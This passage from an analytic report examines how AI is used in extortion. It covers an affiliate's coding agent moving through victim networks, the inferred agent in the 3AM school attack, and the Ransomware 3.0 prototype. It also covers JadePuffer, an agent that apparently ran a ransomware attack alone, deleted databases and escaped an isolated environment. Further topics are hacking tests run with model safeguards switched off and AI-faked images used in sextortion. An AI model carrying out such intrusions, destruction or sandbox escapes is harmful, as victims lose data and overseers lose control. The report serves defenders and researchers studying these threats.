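If all seventeen organizations with deep intrusions received a demand and only the one in the negotiation paid, the payment rate would be about 6%. At that rate, the attacks would be profitable at the lower cost and lose money at the higher one. So an AI agent's value to this affiliate depends heavily on how much it reduced the cost of an attack, and nobody outside the group knows that cost.

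The traced payments don't show that AI raised Aurora's income. TRM Labs traced payments across the whole group, so some may have gone to affiliates who never used Cursor. CloudSEK does not say whether the victim in the negotiation was one of the ten in Gambit's report. The group was also new when the affiliate began using the agent, so there is no earlier period to compare.

The agent's known tasks make it even less likely that it affected the ransom itself. It helped the affiliate move through networks, which can lower c or turn a failed intrusion into a successful one. No published evidence shows that it read a victim's financial records to set the demand, as Claude did for GTG-2002. Even among the clearest successes, where agents gained control of the victim's domain, three victims later appeared on the leak site, which suggests that they had not paid.

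A better test would compare payments from victims the affiliate attacked with the agent to payments from similar victims attacked without it. But there were at most four payments, which is too few for even that comparison to show much.

### How Bitdefender inferred an agent in the 3AM attack

The Aurora researchers had the criminals' chat logs, but investigators usually see only what happened on the victim's machines. In September 2026, an affiliate of another ransomware group, 3AM, broke into the network of a group of UK schools. The security company Bitdefender had to judge from the attacker's commands alone whether a person or a model had written them.

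Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, gives Bitdefender's account and divides attacks that involve AI into three types:

- In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malware, often in large quantities.
- In an AI-assisted attack, human developers build the tools and use AI to work faster.
- In an AI-operated attack, AI carries out the intrusion by choosing commands, reading the results and adjusting.

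An attack can belong to more than one type, since the first two types concern how criminals make their tools and the AI-operated type concerns who uses them. Aurora's attacks were partly AI-operated, because agents searched victims' networks, while the ransomware that GTG-5004 sold was AI-generated. None of the three types covers what happens after the theft, such as sorting files, setting a demand or writing to the victim. These tasks affect income most directly, so a classification built around malware and intrusions can miss the uses of AI that matter most to an extortionist.

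Bitdefender considers the 3AM attack a hybrid, with a person at the keyboard for some of it and an AI agent apparently doing the rest. Its main evidence is the time between attempts. On September 13 the attacker ran a command that did not work and then tried three more times:

| Attempt | Change from the previous attempt | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Second | None | 41 seconds |
| Third | One part of the command | 49 seconds |
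| Fourth | Complete rewrite for a different tool | 47 seconds |

Baciu infers from the timing of the commands that a person may have chosen each task while a model handled the retries. Across nine retries, the delay ranged from 40 to 101 seconds regardless of how much the command changed, whereas a person would normally need longer to rewrite a command than to repeat it. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Before the retries, the commands were simpler and two to sixteen minutes apart, which matches the pace of someone reading the output and deciding what to do.

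The commands also contained errors typical of a model. One tried to reach the schools' backup software with connection and login settings that did not match the manufacturer's documentation, as if half remembered. Other signs of a model were numbered versions of the same script and self-labeled output.

The attacker used this method to link the schools' separate domains so that accounts from one could log on to another. A single wrong detail makes the setup fail, and the fix is usually to read the error message and try again. Baciu thinks this kind of work suits a model, but presents that view as an interpretation. Defenders can easily notice new links between domains because organizations rarely create them.

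Timing is weaker evidence than a chat log. A slow connection to the victim's machine could explain why repeating an unchanged command took 41 seconds, but not why a complete rewrite took only six seconds longer. An experienced attacker who had prepared alternative commands could produce the same pattern. Nine retries are also a small sample. The unusual errors and labels make a model the best explanation, but each sign on its own could have come from a person.

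Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's computer, so it could not identify the model or tell whether it ran locally or on a provider's service. Bitdefender also could not confirm that software connected the model to the victim's network. A person might have copied each result into a chat window and pasted the reply back, and the delays of 40 to 101 seconds were long enough for that.

A person who copies and pastes has to attend to every attempt, while an agent that retries by itself frees that person to work on other victims. Ten retries would take about seven to seventeen minutes at the observed pace, and a criminal with several agents could run them at the same time. Bitdefender's evidence supports the view that the model reduced the skill and typing the attacker needed, but it does not establish that one person could attack more schools at once.

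### How much extortion involves AI

CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) reported in October that criminals had exploited AI in attacks on 84% of surveyed victims. Sophos found only three cases in a year of its work in which attackers had used AI as a tool. The two results measure different things, so both could be accurate.

The 84% comes from Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026). Semperis sells products that protect and restore the systems organizations use to manage logins. The survey covered 1,200 IT and security professionals, all at organizations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*).

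Semperis reports that 40% of respondents had been victims of an AI-based attack, and that 44% said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. The figures add up to 84%, which suggests the headline figure combines them. An attacker who abuses a company's chatbot to reach its files may not be using AI to plan or carry out the attack, so the 40% figure is closer to the share of victims who believe criminals used AI against them.

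The CBS headline also reports a share of victims as a share of attacks. In the previous year, 69% of the respondents' organizations had suffered more than one successful ransomware attack. A company attacked several times could count toward the 84% even if only one of those attacks involved AI.

Victims are also often poorly placed to judge how an attacker used AI. Bitdefender had detailed records of the 3AM attack and still could not say for certain how the attacker had used a model. Most victims know less. They may infer AI use from a well-written email or a fast attack, and in 2026 they have heard a great deal about AI-powered crime. Proofpoint, a company that sells email security, surveyed 953 security professionals in twelve countries in March and April 2026. Among organizations that ransomware had affected, 65% said AI had made the attacks more effective. To judge that, a victim has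 to estimate how the attack would have gone without AI, which is even harder than working out how AI was used.

Semperis's respondents may also be unusual. Their organizations paid a ransom in 59% of cases, compared with 25% of the victims in the Dutch study by Meurs and colleagues, though the comparison is loose because the years and countries differ. Thirty-seven percent reported threats against employees' relatives or friends, and 19% reported a physical intrusion by attackers. The survey may have attracted people who had experienced particularly severe attacks, or respondents may have interpreted the questions broadly.

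Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed twelve months of cases, ending on June 29, 2026, from the company's service that monitors customers' networks and responds to attacks. Staff had tagged 86 cases for AI involvement. On review, 34 were genuine, 25 involved harmless AI programming tools that had set off alarms, and 27 merely contained an AI-related keyword. Analysts added four cases from other investigations, for a total of 38.

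In 35 of the 38 cases, AI was the bait or the target. Most of these attacks tricked people into installing malware that posed as AI software, usually Claude. The attackers themselves used AI in only three cases, all among the four that analysts had added. Because the tagging system found none of these three, the low total is weak evidence that criminals rarely use AI.

Two of the three cases are connected to ransomware. One is the testing operation with a dozen agents, which Sophos could document because the attacker had left the entire setup on a device that the company could examine. The other is a break-in where some commands had the long explanatory comments and uniform layout typical of a model's code. Sophos considers AI involvement possible but unproven. The ransomware, which a model may have written, encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim could not read the demand.

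In the third case, Sophos recovered the source code of a remote-control program. The development history listed an account named "claude" as a contributor, which left little doubt that the programmer had used a coding agent. Such clear evidence is rare because a finished program may contain no trace of how its author wrote it.

A simple calculation shows why surveys and casework diverge. Let u be the share of attacks in which criminals use AI. Let d be the chance that a victim or investigator recognizes that use, and f the chance that they report AI in an attack that did not involve it. The share of attacks reported as involving AI is then

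u·d + (1 − u)·f

Victims guess freely, so their d and f may both be high. Investigators who demand proof have a low d and an f close to zero. The table compares the two groups using invented values.

| True share of attacks with AI (u) | Reported by victims (d = 60%, f = 35%) | Confirmed by investigators (d = 1%, f = 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 57.5% | 0.9% |

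*All figures are invented.*

In this example, the true share rises by 80 percentage points, but the share of victims who report AI rises by only 20. A survey result of 40% would mean a true share of 20%. If victims wrongly reported AI in 20% of the attacks that didn't use it, instead of 35%, the same result would mean a true share of 50%. Survey figures therefore can't give a reliable estimate of the true share unless we know how often victims guess wrong.

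Investigators, by contrast, can count only the cases they confirm, so their figures are a minimum and the true number may be many times higher. Sophos says that AI assistance often leaves no trace in the data it collects, and that actual use is probably higher than any security company can prove. Its casework also covers all kinds of intrusion, so dividing the three cases by the total would not give their share of ransomware attacks.

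The answer also depends on what counts as using AI. The broadest definition would include a criminal who asks a chatbot to translate a ransom note. Sophos's scale runs from attacks where a person uses something AI has produced, through malware that queries a model while running, to attacks that AI carries out toward a goal a person has set. Sophos puts the testing workshop at the lowest level, which it calls "AI-generated", whereas Bitdefender's definitions would make it AI-assisted. Two companies could therefore publish different percentages for the same attacks.

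The payoff depends more on which task the criminal hands over to AI. In a recent DragonForce case, Sophos strongly suspects that the extortionists used AI to write a report during the negotiation. The report analyzed the stolen data in detail, including personal information and the victim's legal risks, to push the victim to pay. Such a report would barely affect a count of AI-operated attacks, but it is meant to raise the payment rate p and the ransom R. Sophos does not say whether the victim paid.

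The evidence is consistent with widespread use of AI for small tasks and much less frequent use of agents inside victims' networks, but it can't support a percentage for either. The judgment that agents are used less often may already be out of date. Sophos found no confirmed case of an agent driving an attack in the twelve months to June 29, 2026, but Aurora's agents had been working inside victims' networks since April. Sophos recovered the records of their activity only in late August.

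## JadePuffer: ransomware run by an AI agent

In the Aurora and 3AM attacks, people still did much of the work. In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig described an attack that it believes an AI agent carried out from the first break-in to the ransom note. It named the attacker JadePuffer. Researchers had built a similar system in a lab a year earlier, and their tests show more precisely which steps a model can complete and where it goes wrong.

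### The Ransomware 3.0 prototype

Most ransomware contains finished code for encrypting files. The prototype that Raz, Udeshi and colleagues described in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) instead contained instructions in plain English. On a victim's machine, it sent each instruction to a language model, ran the code the model wrote, and had the model check the result. If the code failed, the model received an explanation and tried again.

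The model surveyed the machine, picked out sensitive files, decided whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and wrote a ransom note. A person started the program but made no decisions after that.

The New York University researchers used two open-weight models from OpenAI, one with 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 120 billion. They avoided commercial services because providers block such requests and suspend the accounts that make them. They tested the prototype on a personal computer, a company server and a small computer standing in for an industrial controller. For each machine, they prepared ten different sets of 200 to 500 files, with ten sensitive files in each set.

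| Result | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files correctly identified | 63% | 69% |
| Runs that extracted the files' contents, by machine | 90–100% | 10–40% |
| Runs that stole files from the personal computer | 50% | 70% |
| Runs that encrypted files on the server | 80% | 90% |
| Runs that destroyed files on the controller | 90% | 100% |
| Runs that produced a ransom note | 100% | 100% |

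The larger model did worse at extracting file contents because it often refused to open private files, but these refusals did not stop the attack. In one run, the model refused to read the files but still encrypted nine of the ten sensitive ones, so the refusal only made the ransom note less personal.

The smaller model's encryption errors matter more for extortion. Its encryption code followed the intended method in only one of the eight runs where the researchers checked it. An attacker could usually adapt the decryption tool to fit the error, but in rare cases the files might be lost for good, even if the attacker intended to return them. The larger model's encryption code was always correct.

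Raz and colleagues estimate that a complete run cost about $0.70 at the price of GPT-5, a commercial model from OpenAI, and would cost near zero with an open-weight model on the attacker's own hardware. Both figures cover only the middle of an extortion. The prototype started on a machine that the attacker had already broken into. It did not spread to other machines or hide from security software, and nobody negotiated or collected a payment. The $0.70 is therefore a small part of the cost per target c, and the experiment gives no information about income.

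Security researchers at first mistook the prototype for criminals' work. The New York team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, and the security company ESET found it there. In August 2025, ESET announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware and called it PromptLock. ESET had seen no attacks that used it, and later confirmed that it was the academic prototype.

### What JadePuffer did

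Sysdig recorded an attacker's commands during a live intrusion, which is better evidence than a file on a scanning service. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls the attack the first documented case of ransomware run by an agent. The attack began on an internet-facing server with Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications with language models. The agent used a known flaw to run its own code there. It searched the server for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to cloud and AI services, and probed the systems around it.

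The agent then used this server to attack another one, which held an organization's production database and the settings its other programs needed to run. It logged in to the database as an administrator. Sysdig does not know where the agent got the password.

Sysdig captured more than 600 payloads, the separate pieces of code that the agent sent during the operation. One series shows how the agent responded when it could not log in to an administrator account it had created for itself.

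| Time after the failed login | Agent's action |
|---|---|
| 12 seconds | Tried a different account and tested one possible cause of the failure |
| 31 seconds | Deleted the new account and created it again by another method |
| 42 seconds | Logged in |

With control of the server, the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items and deleted the originals. It left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and an email address. It then deleted entire databases, which it had ranked by expected return in its code comments. In one comment, the agent wrote that the attacker had already copied the data elsewhere, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

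None of the techniques was new, and some of the flaws had been public for at least five years. Combining them was the skilled part, and it used to require an experienced person.

### The evidence for autonomy

Speed is the best evidence that no person was typing. The retries in the 3AM attack took at least 40 seconds each, long enough for a person to copy and paste. JadePuffer's agent took 12 seconds and then 19, and the second payload contained 15 lines of code. Its corrections also matched the cause of each failure. When the database rejected one deletion because other data depended on it, the next payload dealt with that dependency, whereas a fixed script would have repeated the command or stopped.

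The comments in the code are weaker evidence. People rarely explain their reasoning in commands they will use only once, while language models routinely do. The comments show that a model wrote the commands, but a person could still have chosen when to run them.

Clark also reports that, in sessions weeks apart, the agent read text planted on the target and acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. This could be the strongest evidence of an AI agent, since an ordinary scanning program does not understand sentences. But Sysdig has not published the text or the agent's reaction, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence.

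This evidence does not show who planned the attack, because Clark had no access to the agent's instructions. A person may have chosen the database server and supplied its password. The evidence that the agent carried out the attack on its own is much stronger than the evidence that it chose the target. Automating the execution still matters for costs, because it takes up most of the hours in an intrusion.

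Sysdig's view of the damage was also indirect. The planted text, and a reference to a "jail" holding one of the stolen files, suggest that the Langflow server was a decoy for observing attackers, though Sysdig does not say so. If it was, the database server was the only real victim, and Sysdig saw it only through what it captured on the Langflow server. The figure of 1,342 items appears in the ransom note that the agent wrote, and agents sometimes exaggerate, as those in the testing workshop that Sophos found had done. Judging by its follow-up commands, the agent probably did real damage, but nobody has published an examination of the database server.

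Unlike Aurora, JadePuffer has not received a second look from another company. WatchGuard's *Ransomware* entry on JadePuffer says that most of what is known comes from Sysdig, and Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER* article quotes Sysdig's findings. Sysdig does not name the victim, and it sells products that detect such attacks. It did publish the attacker's network addresses and code samples, which other companies can check against their own records.

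### A second attack with better ransomware

JadePuffer returned to the same Langflow server within weeks. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker now had a purpose-built ransomware program called Encforge. It targets about 180 file types, including those used to store trained AI models and their training data.

The agent first tried to download Encforge to the server and failed. Over about five and a half minutes, it wrote and revised six scripts, each correcting a fault in the one before, until it could escape from the isolated environment where Langflow ran and reach the host computer. Clark describes this as the same behavior as the 31-second repair, applied to a harder problem. The attack is good evidence that the agent could improvise, but not that the extortion succeeded. The account gives no count of files that Encforge encrypted, and Sysdig's researchers obtained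 their copy of the program from the attacker's own server.

Clark attributes both attacks to the same operator mainly because both ransom notes gave the same email address. Sysdig had already published that address, so an imitator could have copied it, but would then have sent any paying victims to someone else.

Encforge fixed the main commercial flaw in the first attack. It locks each encryption key so that only the holder of a matching private key can open it, which should let the operator restore a paying victim's files. The new ransom note also told victims to write for payment instructions, where the first had given a Bitcoin address. Encryption and payment are the two steps where an improvised mistake costs the extortionist the whole ransom, and JadePuffer's operator stopped leaving either to the agent. Sysdig does not know whether a person or a model wrote Encforge.

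The program cannot steal data, and Sysdig found no leak site, so the operator's only leverage was the victim's need for the files. Clark estimates that rebuilding one specialized AI model costs $75,000 to $500,000. If that is the most a victim would pay, the kidnapping game of Cartwright and colleagues predicts a demand of a third as much, or about $25,000 to $167,000, under the same assumptions as in the earlier example. A trained model is a set of files, so an offline copy protects it like any other file. Clark writes that organizations often cannot restore encrypted models from backups, but this is true only if they have no recent copy.

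### A ransom that buys nothing

A victim of the first attack who paid would probably have got nothing back. The agent generated a random key and displayed it once, but Clark found that it did not save the key or send it anywhere. A copy might survive in the agent's logs, since the agent evidently read the results of its other commands, but a victim could not rely on that. The key also could not restore the databases that the agent had deleted.

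The payment might not have reached the extortionist either. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example in documentation for Bitcoin developers, so it appears many times in the text used to train language models. The address is also in use. It has received about 46 bitcoins over 737 transactions, and someone has transferred every deposit out. Sysdig could not tell whether the agent reproduced the address from its training data, in which case a stranger would have collected the ransom, or whether the operator controls the address and gave it to the agent.

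If the agent made up the address, the extortionist's share k was zero. The expected profit, p·k·R − c − e, is then a loss of c + e, even if every technical step of the attack succeeds and every victim pays.

ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal forums, concluded after Sysdig's first report that agents' payloads were still unreliable and would probably produce extortion demands that did not work. It expected the next such campaign to come from an obscure attacker rather than one of the ten leading groups, which have a reputation to lose if they supply a decryption key that doesn't work.

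Broken attacks could also reduce what other extortionists earn. In the model of Laszka and colleagues, where payment always restores the data, a victim pays any ransom r up to the expected loss L/b. If payment works only with probability v, a victim who compares average costs pays when

r ≤ v·L/b

In the Dutch cases that Meurs and colleagues studied, v was about 97.5%. The table shows the most a victim would pay for a key worth $150,000 if some share of all attacks came from agents that lose the key and victims could not tell these attacks from others.

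| Share of attacks where the key is lost | Chance that paying works (v) | Highest ransom the victim would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.5% | $146,250 |
| 10% | 87.8% | $131,625 |
| 50% | 48.8% | $73,125 |
| 90% | 9.8% | $14,625 |

*The shares and the value of the key are invented.*

Reliable groups would then lose income because of other criminals' mistakes, and they cannot stop a stranger from running a faulty agent. This is an externality like the one between victims, except that criminals bear the harm. Some victims who would have paid might invest in backups instead, which would lower ransoms further.

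Victims can often tell which attackers are able to decrypt their files, and the argument depends on their being unable to. An attacker who had lost the key could not pass a test decryption like the one Akira offered. Victims who insist on such a test can refuse to pay an attacker like JadePuffer and still buy a key from an established group, so mistrust would mainly affect attackers who cannot prove they can decrypt the files.

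An earlier case also suggests that ransom payments can continue after an outbreak of broken ransomware. In 2017 a program called NotPetya spread around the world and displayed a ransom demand, although its victims had no workable way to recover their data. A quarter of the victims in the Dutch study, all attacked after NotPetya, still paid. But NotPetya was a single outbreak, and cheap agents could continually produce attacks that leave data unrecoverable.

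A lost key also makes no difference to victims who pay only for a promise to delete stolen data, which criminals have broken before.

The damage to trust also doesn't deter the attackers who cause it, because victims learn that the key is missing only after they pay, and the operator can start again under a new name. In the first section's example of a cheap attack, the operator would cover its costs if one victim in a hundred paid for a worthless key.

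For now, broken attacks therefore seem more likely to add damage than to stop victims from paying. Victims lose data that no payment can restore, while established groups can still prove that their keys work. This could change if failures became so common that insurers and negotiators advised clients to assume that no key would work. But Encforge suggests that operators fix such faults quickly once they notice them, so any loss of trust may not last.

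### What an autonomous intrusion costs

Sysdig could not see how much JadePuffer's operator spent. Clark notes that an agent running on stolen access to an AI service costs its operator almost nothing, but somebody still pays for the computing. The best measurement of the full cost comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), in which Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published the results of its hardest hacking test.

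Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute built over five months with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design. In earlier tests, the institute had deliberately left a weak path for models to find. This time it followed good security practice and planted no such path, so a model had to find its own way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models.

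| Model | Runs that compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026.

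Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that favored the model. The testers had switched off its safeguards against cyber misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model more initial access than the designers intended. The $168 is therefore the cost of an attack under these favorable conditions.

The payoff formula gives a break-even payment rate of about 0.2% if each target costs $168 and each payment brings the extortionist $90,000, but this is a lower limit. If only one attempt in ten led to a demand, the cost per target would rise to $1,680 and the break-even rate to 1.9%. The $168 also excludes the cost of reading the stolen files, negotiating and laundering the money, because the test stopped before the extortion began.

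The absence of defenders may matter more than the price. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder in each hour, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would have about a 45% chance of finishing, and one lasting 42.6 hours about 11%. Including the attempts that defenders stop, each success would cost up to about $370 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $3,800 with GPT-6 Astra. The detection rate is invented, but the example shows that a faster model helps an attacker, apart from any savings on computing, because defenders have less time to stop the attack.

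Some evidence suggests that real defenses would still help. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52% on tasks that tested evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. That evaluation did not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which was much faster in the institute's test.

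The safeguards that the institute switched off would also hinder a criminal. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its limits on cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can avoid such limits by using an open-weight model, but it would be a weaker one. Using results up to February 2026, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the leading ones in hacking by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. It warned that this finding did not show whether open-weight models would match the larger advances that followed.

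Criminals can attack a neglected network without the strongest AI model. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers combine agent software designed for authorized security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploit old weaknesses, and JadePuffer also relied on old flaws. The organizations most exposed to cheap autonomous extortion are therefore those that have not fixed known flaws, including many that would once have been too small to be worth a skilled criminal's time.

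## Sextortion with AI-made images

Extortionists who target individuals have long relied on small payments from many victims. In financial sextortion, the blackmailer wants money rather than more sexual images, and many victims are teenage boys. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is a US nonprofit that collects reports of child sexual exploitation and passes them to the police. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, offenders often use a fake social media account to persuade a boy to send a nude picture, then immediately start demanding money.

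The victim's main fear is that friends and relatives will see the picture. Some threats show a boy's picture next to a list of his contacts, so he knows who would receive it, according to *Analysis of Report Remove* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that gets child sexual abuse images removed from the internet.

This kind of blackmail has also become much faster. NCMEC staff noticed the change in late 2023, according to Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025). Before then, contact between offender and child lasted days or even years.

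### What a fake image changes

Blackmailers used to need a real picture, and many of the people they approached presumably never sent one. IWF analysts report that offenders can now use AI to make explicit pictures of young people who have never shared any. *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (IWF, 2026) recounts a July 2026 warning from the IWF and Britain's National Crime Agency that everyday photos are enough to make such pictures. *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens* (Desai, 2026) reports that Canada's national tipline has also found criminals using AI to make sexualized fakes of children and extort money.

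A fake does not have to frighten people as much as a real picture to earn more. Let s be the share of people approached who send a real picture, and p the payment rate among those who do. The blackmailer then collects from a share s·p of everyone approached. With fakes, everyone approached can receive a threat. If a share g of them pay, and the ransom is the same, fakes bring in more when

g > s·p

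In a hypothetical example, one boy in ten sends a picture and 30% of those boys pay, so 3% of all the boys approached pay. Fake images would bring in more if more than 3% of recipients paid. They also take less time per target because the extortionist doesn't have to spend hours winning a boy's trust.

Fakes also make the usual advice to children never to send nude pictures less effective, because a child who follows it can still be threatened. In the long run, fakes might weaken the threat too, because if everyone knows they are common, a victim can call any picture fake, even a real one, and friends may believe the victim. But that helps only a victim who is calm enough to think of it, and a fake can humiliate someone even if nobody thinks it is real.

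A language model could also hold the conversations. It can write in many languages and chat with far more people at once than a person can. There is less evidence that blackmailers use models this way than that they use AI-made images. Several blackmailers whom Erika Kinetz of the Associated Press (AP) met in Nigeria had learned the trade from friends, according to FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026). Blackmail scripts also circulate openly online, as Kinetz reports in Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026). Since these scripts already supply some of the messages, a model would help most with victims who give unexpected answers or speak a language the blackmailer does not know.

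### The death of Elijah Heacock

Elijah Heacock was a 16-year-old from Glasgow, Kentucky, according to *Death of Kentucky teen sparks investigation into possible sextortion scheme* (Forrester, 2025). In February 2025 he received a message with an AI-generated nude picture of himself. The sender demanded $3,000 to keep it from his friends and family. Heacock died by suicide shortly afterward (CBS News, *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes*).

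The teenager died in a hospital on February 28. His parents learned of the blackmail when they found the messages on his phone while doctors were still trying to save him, according to NewsNation's *Teen dies by suicide after scam involving AI-generated images*. His parents say the picture was made with AI.

Most of the public account comes from the family. The Manchester Enterprise's *Officials investigating possible sextortion case after teen’s death* reports that the county sheriff's office confirmed it was investigating the death but gave no further details, and that the FBI would not say whether it had opened a case. The family faced about $30,000 in funeral and medical costs, ten times what the blackmailer had demanded.

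NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who have taken their own lives after financial sextortion. Paul Raffile, a cybersecurity analyst, has counted more than 60 such deaths among teenagers worldwide since the end of 2021. Neither count is limited to cases with fake images. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire and Florida Atlantic University found that teenagers who had experienced sextortion were nine times more likely to attempt suicide. The comparison doesn't show how much of that difference the blackmail caused, because teenagers who were already struggling may be easier to blackmail.

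### What the official figures count

The main reporting bodies count different groups of victims.

| Body | Who sends the reports | Sextortion reports in 2025 | Most recent figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Members of the public | More than 75,000 | – |
| NCMEC, all sextortion of children | Mostly online platforms | More than 80,000 | – |
| NCMEC, financial sextortion of children | Mostly online platforms | More than 50,000 | More than 40,000 by August |
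| IWF | Mostly UK children | 394 | Above the 2025 total by midyear |

The FBI figure comes from its Internet Crime Complaint Center. CyberScoop reports that the center forwarded more than 5,700 of the complaints to NCMEC, so adding the FBI and NCMEC totals would count some cases twice. The IWF figure is small because it covers only reports that were made through Report Remove, a British service for children, and that contained confirmed abuse images. Analysts label a report as sextortion only if the child mentions it or the image shows it. Boys sent in 98% of the reports with that label.

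All these figures probably leave out most victims. In the survey by the Wisconsin and Florida researchers, nearly 15% of US middle and high school students said they had been victims of sextortion, three times the share a decade earlier. That would be millions of young people nationwide, though the survey's definition may include threats from former partners and classmates.

Changes in reporting rules make the trend hard to interpret. Financial sextortion reports to NCMEC rose 70%, from 13,842 in the first half of 2024 to 23,593 in the first half of 2025, according to NCMEC's *Spike in Online Crimes Against Children a Wake-Up Call* (2025). Readers can estimate the other half-years from the annual totals in NCMEC (2026).

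| Period | Financial sextortion reports | Change from previous half-year |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 13,842 | – |
| July–December 2024 | About 22,200 | +60% |
| January–June 2025 | 23,593 | +6% |
| July–December 2025 | About 26,400 | +12% |

Most of the increase came in 2024, the year the US REPORT Act began requiring platforms to report the online enticement of children, a category that includes sextortion. Some of the jump may therefore reflect better reporting. The later growth is harder to explain that way. The 2026 figure works out to between 5,000 and 5,700 reports a month, depending on whether it includes August, up from about 4,400 in late 2025.

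End-to-end encryption lowers the number of reports. Only the sender and recipient can read an encrypted message, so the platform cannot report a threat it contains. NCMEC said the spread of encryption contributed to a 19% fall in its total reports in 2024.

The number of sextortion cases that involve AI is even harder to establish. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, but more than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found possible abuse images in data for training AI models. Those reports contained no usable information about an offender or victim. About 182,000 others concerned people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images. Many of those people may never have blackmailed anyone, and NCMEC lists financial sextortion separately.

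In 2025, IWF analysts confirmed 1,175 reports as containing illegal images. Of these, 394 involved sextortion, and in 221 the child believed that at least some of the images were fake. The IWF has not published how many reports fall into both groups, so the share of sextortion reports in which the child believed images were fake could be anywhere from zero to 56%.

Fakes are becoming more common in these reports. The IWF confirmed 268 reports with suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. But the "suspected fake" label depends on the child's judgment and covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

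### Small payments and fast decisions

In the company cases Palo Alto Networks saw in 2025, the median opening demand was $1.5 million. The blackmailer in the Heacock case demanded $3,000, and a Canadian teenager whom Kinetz interviewed paid $500. A company under attack can call in lawyers, insurers and a professional negotiator, and the Aurora group waited at least two weeks before listing a victim on its leak site. A teenager often faces the demand alone and may decide within hours whether to pay.

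Victims reported $122.5 million in extortion losses to the FBI in 2025, nearly four times the $32.3 million reported for ransomware, though companies may be less willing to tell the FBI what they paid. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) lists 89,129 extortion complaints, so the average loss was about $1,400 per complaint. That average includes people who lost nothing, and a few large losses could account for much of it.

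The division of labor resembles that of ransomware groups, on a smaller scale. Some beginners in Nigeria join "Hustle Kingdoms", groups of young men who live and work together under an experienced scammer who takes a cut of their earnings. Larger criminal organizations have also taken up sextortion. The nonprofit International Justice Mission traced reports of child sextortion to scam compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar.

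The payoff formula shows why automation suits sextortion. Suppose 3% of the people approached pay $500 each, and the blackmailer keeps $300 of each payment. The blackmailer's income then averages $9 per person approached.

| Cost per person approached | Break-even payment rate | Profit per person approached |
|---|---|---|
| $6.00 (mostly human work) | 2% | $3.00 |
| $0.30 (mostly automated) | 0.1% | $8.70 |

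*All figures are invented.*

As with cheap attacks on companies, a small drop in payments could make manual blackmail unprofitable but would barely affect automated blackmail.

### After the victim pays or refuses

The Canadian teenager sent $500 and asked whether they were done. The blackmailer, a Nigerian student named Ayomide, replied, "Not just yet." Kinetz later met Ayomide in Lagos and read the chat histories.

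NCMEC tells families that paying or cooperating "rarely stops blackmail" but does not say how often the demands continue. Its case files probably overstate how often they do, because a victim whose blackmailer went away after one payment has less reason to report it. Still, there is good reason to expect further demands, because a blackmailer with a disposable account, unlike an established ransomware group, has no reputation to protect, and a first payment shows that the victim has money and is frightened.

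No reporting body has published how often blackmailers carry out their threats when a victim refuses to pay. Some of the children who contact the IWF say their pictures are already circulating on messaging apps, while others want to stop a picture from spreading. The IWF does not report which of them had paid.

The blackmailer's incentives suggest that many threats are empty, but a teenager who refuses to pay cannot count on that. Publishing a picture earns nothing from that victim, takes time and may get the blackmailer's account banned. Large companies and ransomware groups follow each other's behavior, but a teenager usually cannot know whether this blackmailer punished the last person who refused, so publication does little to persuade the next victim to pay. Still, sending a picture to a few contacts takes almost no effort, and some blackmailers do it out of anger or to make the next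 demand on the same victim more convincing.

### Advice and image matching

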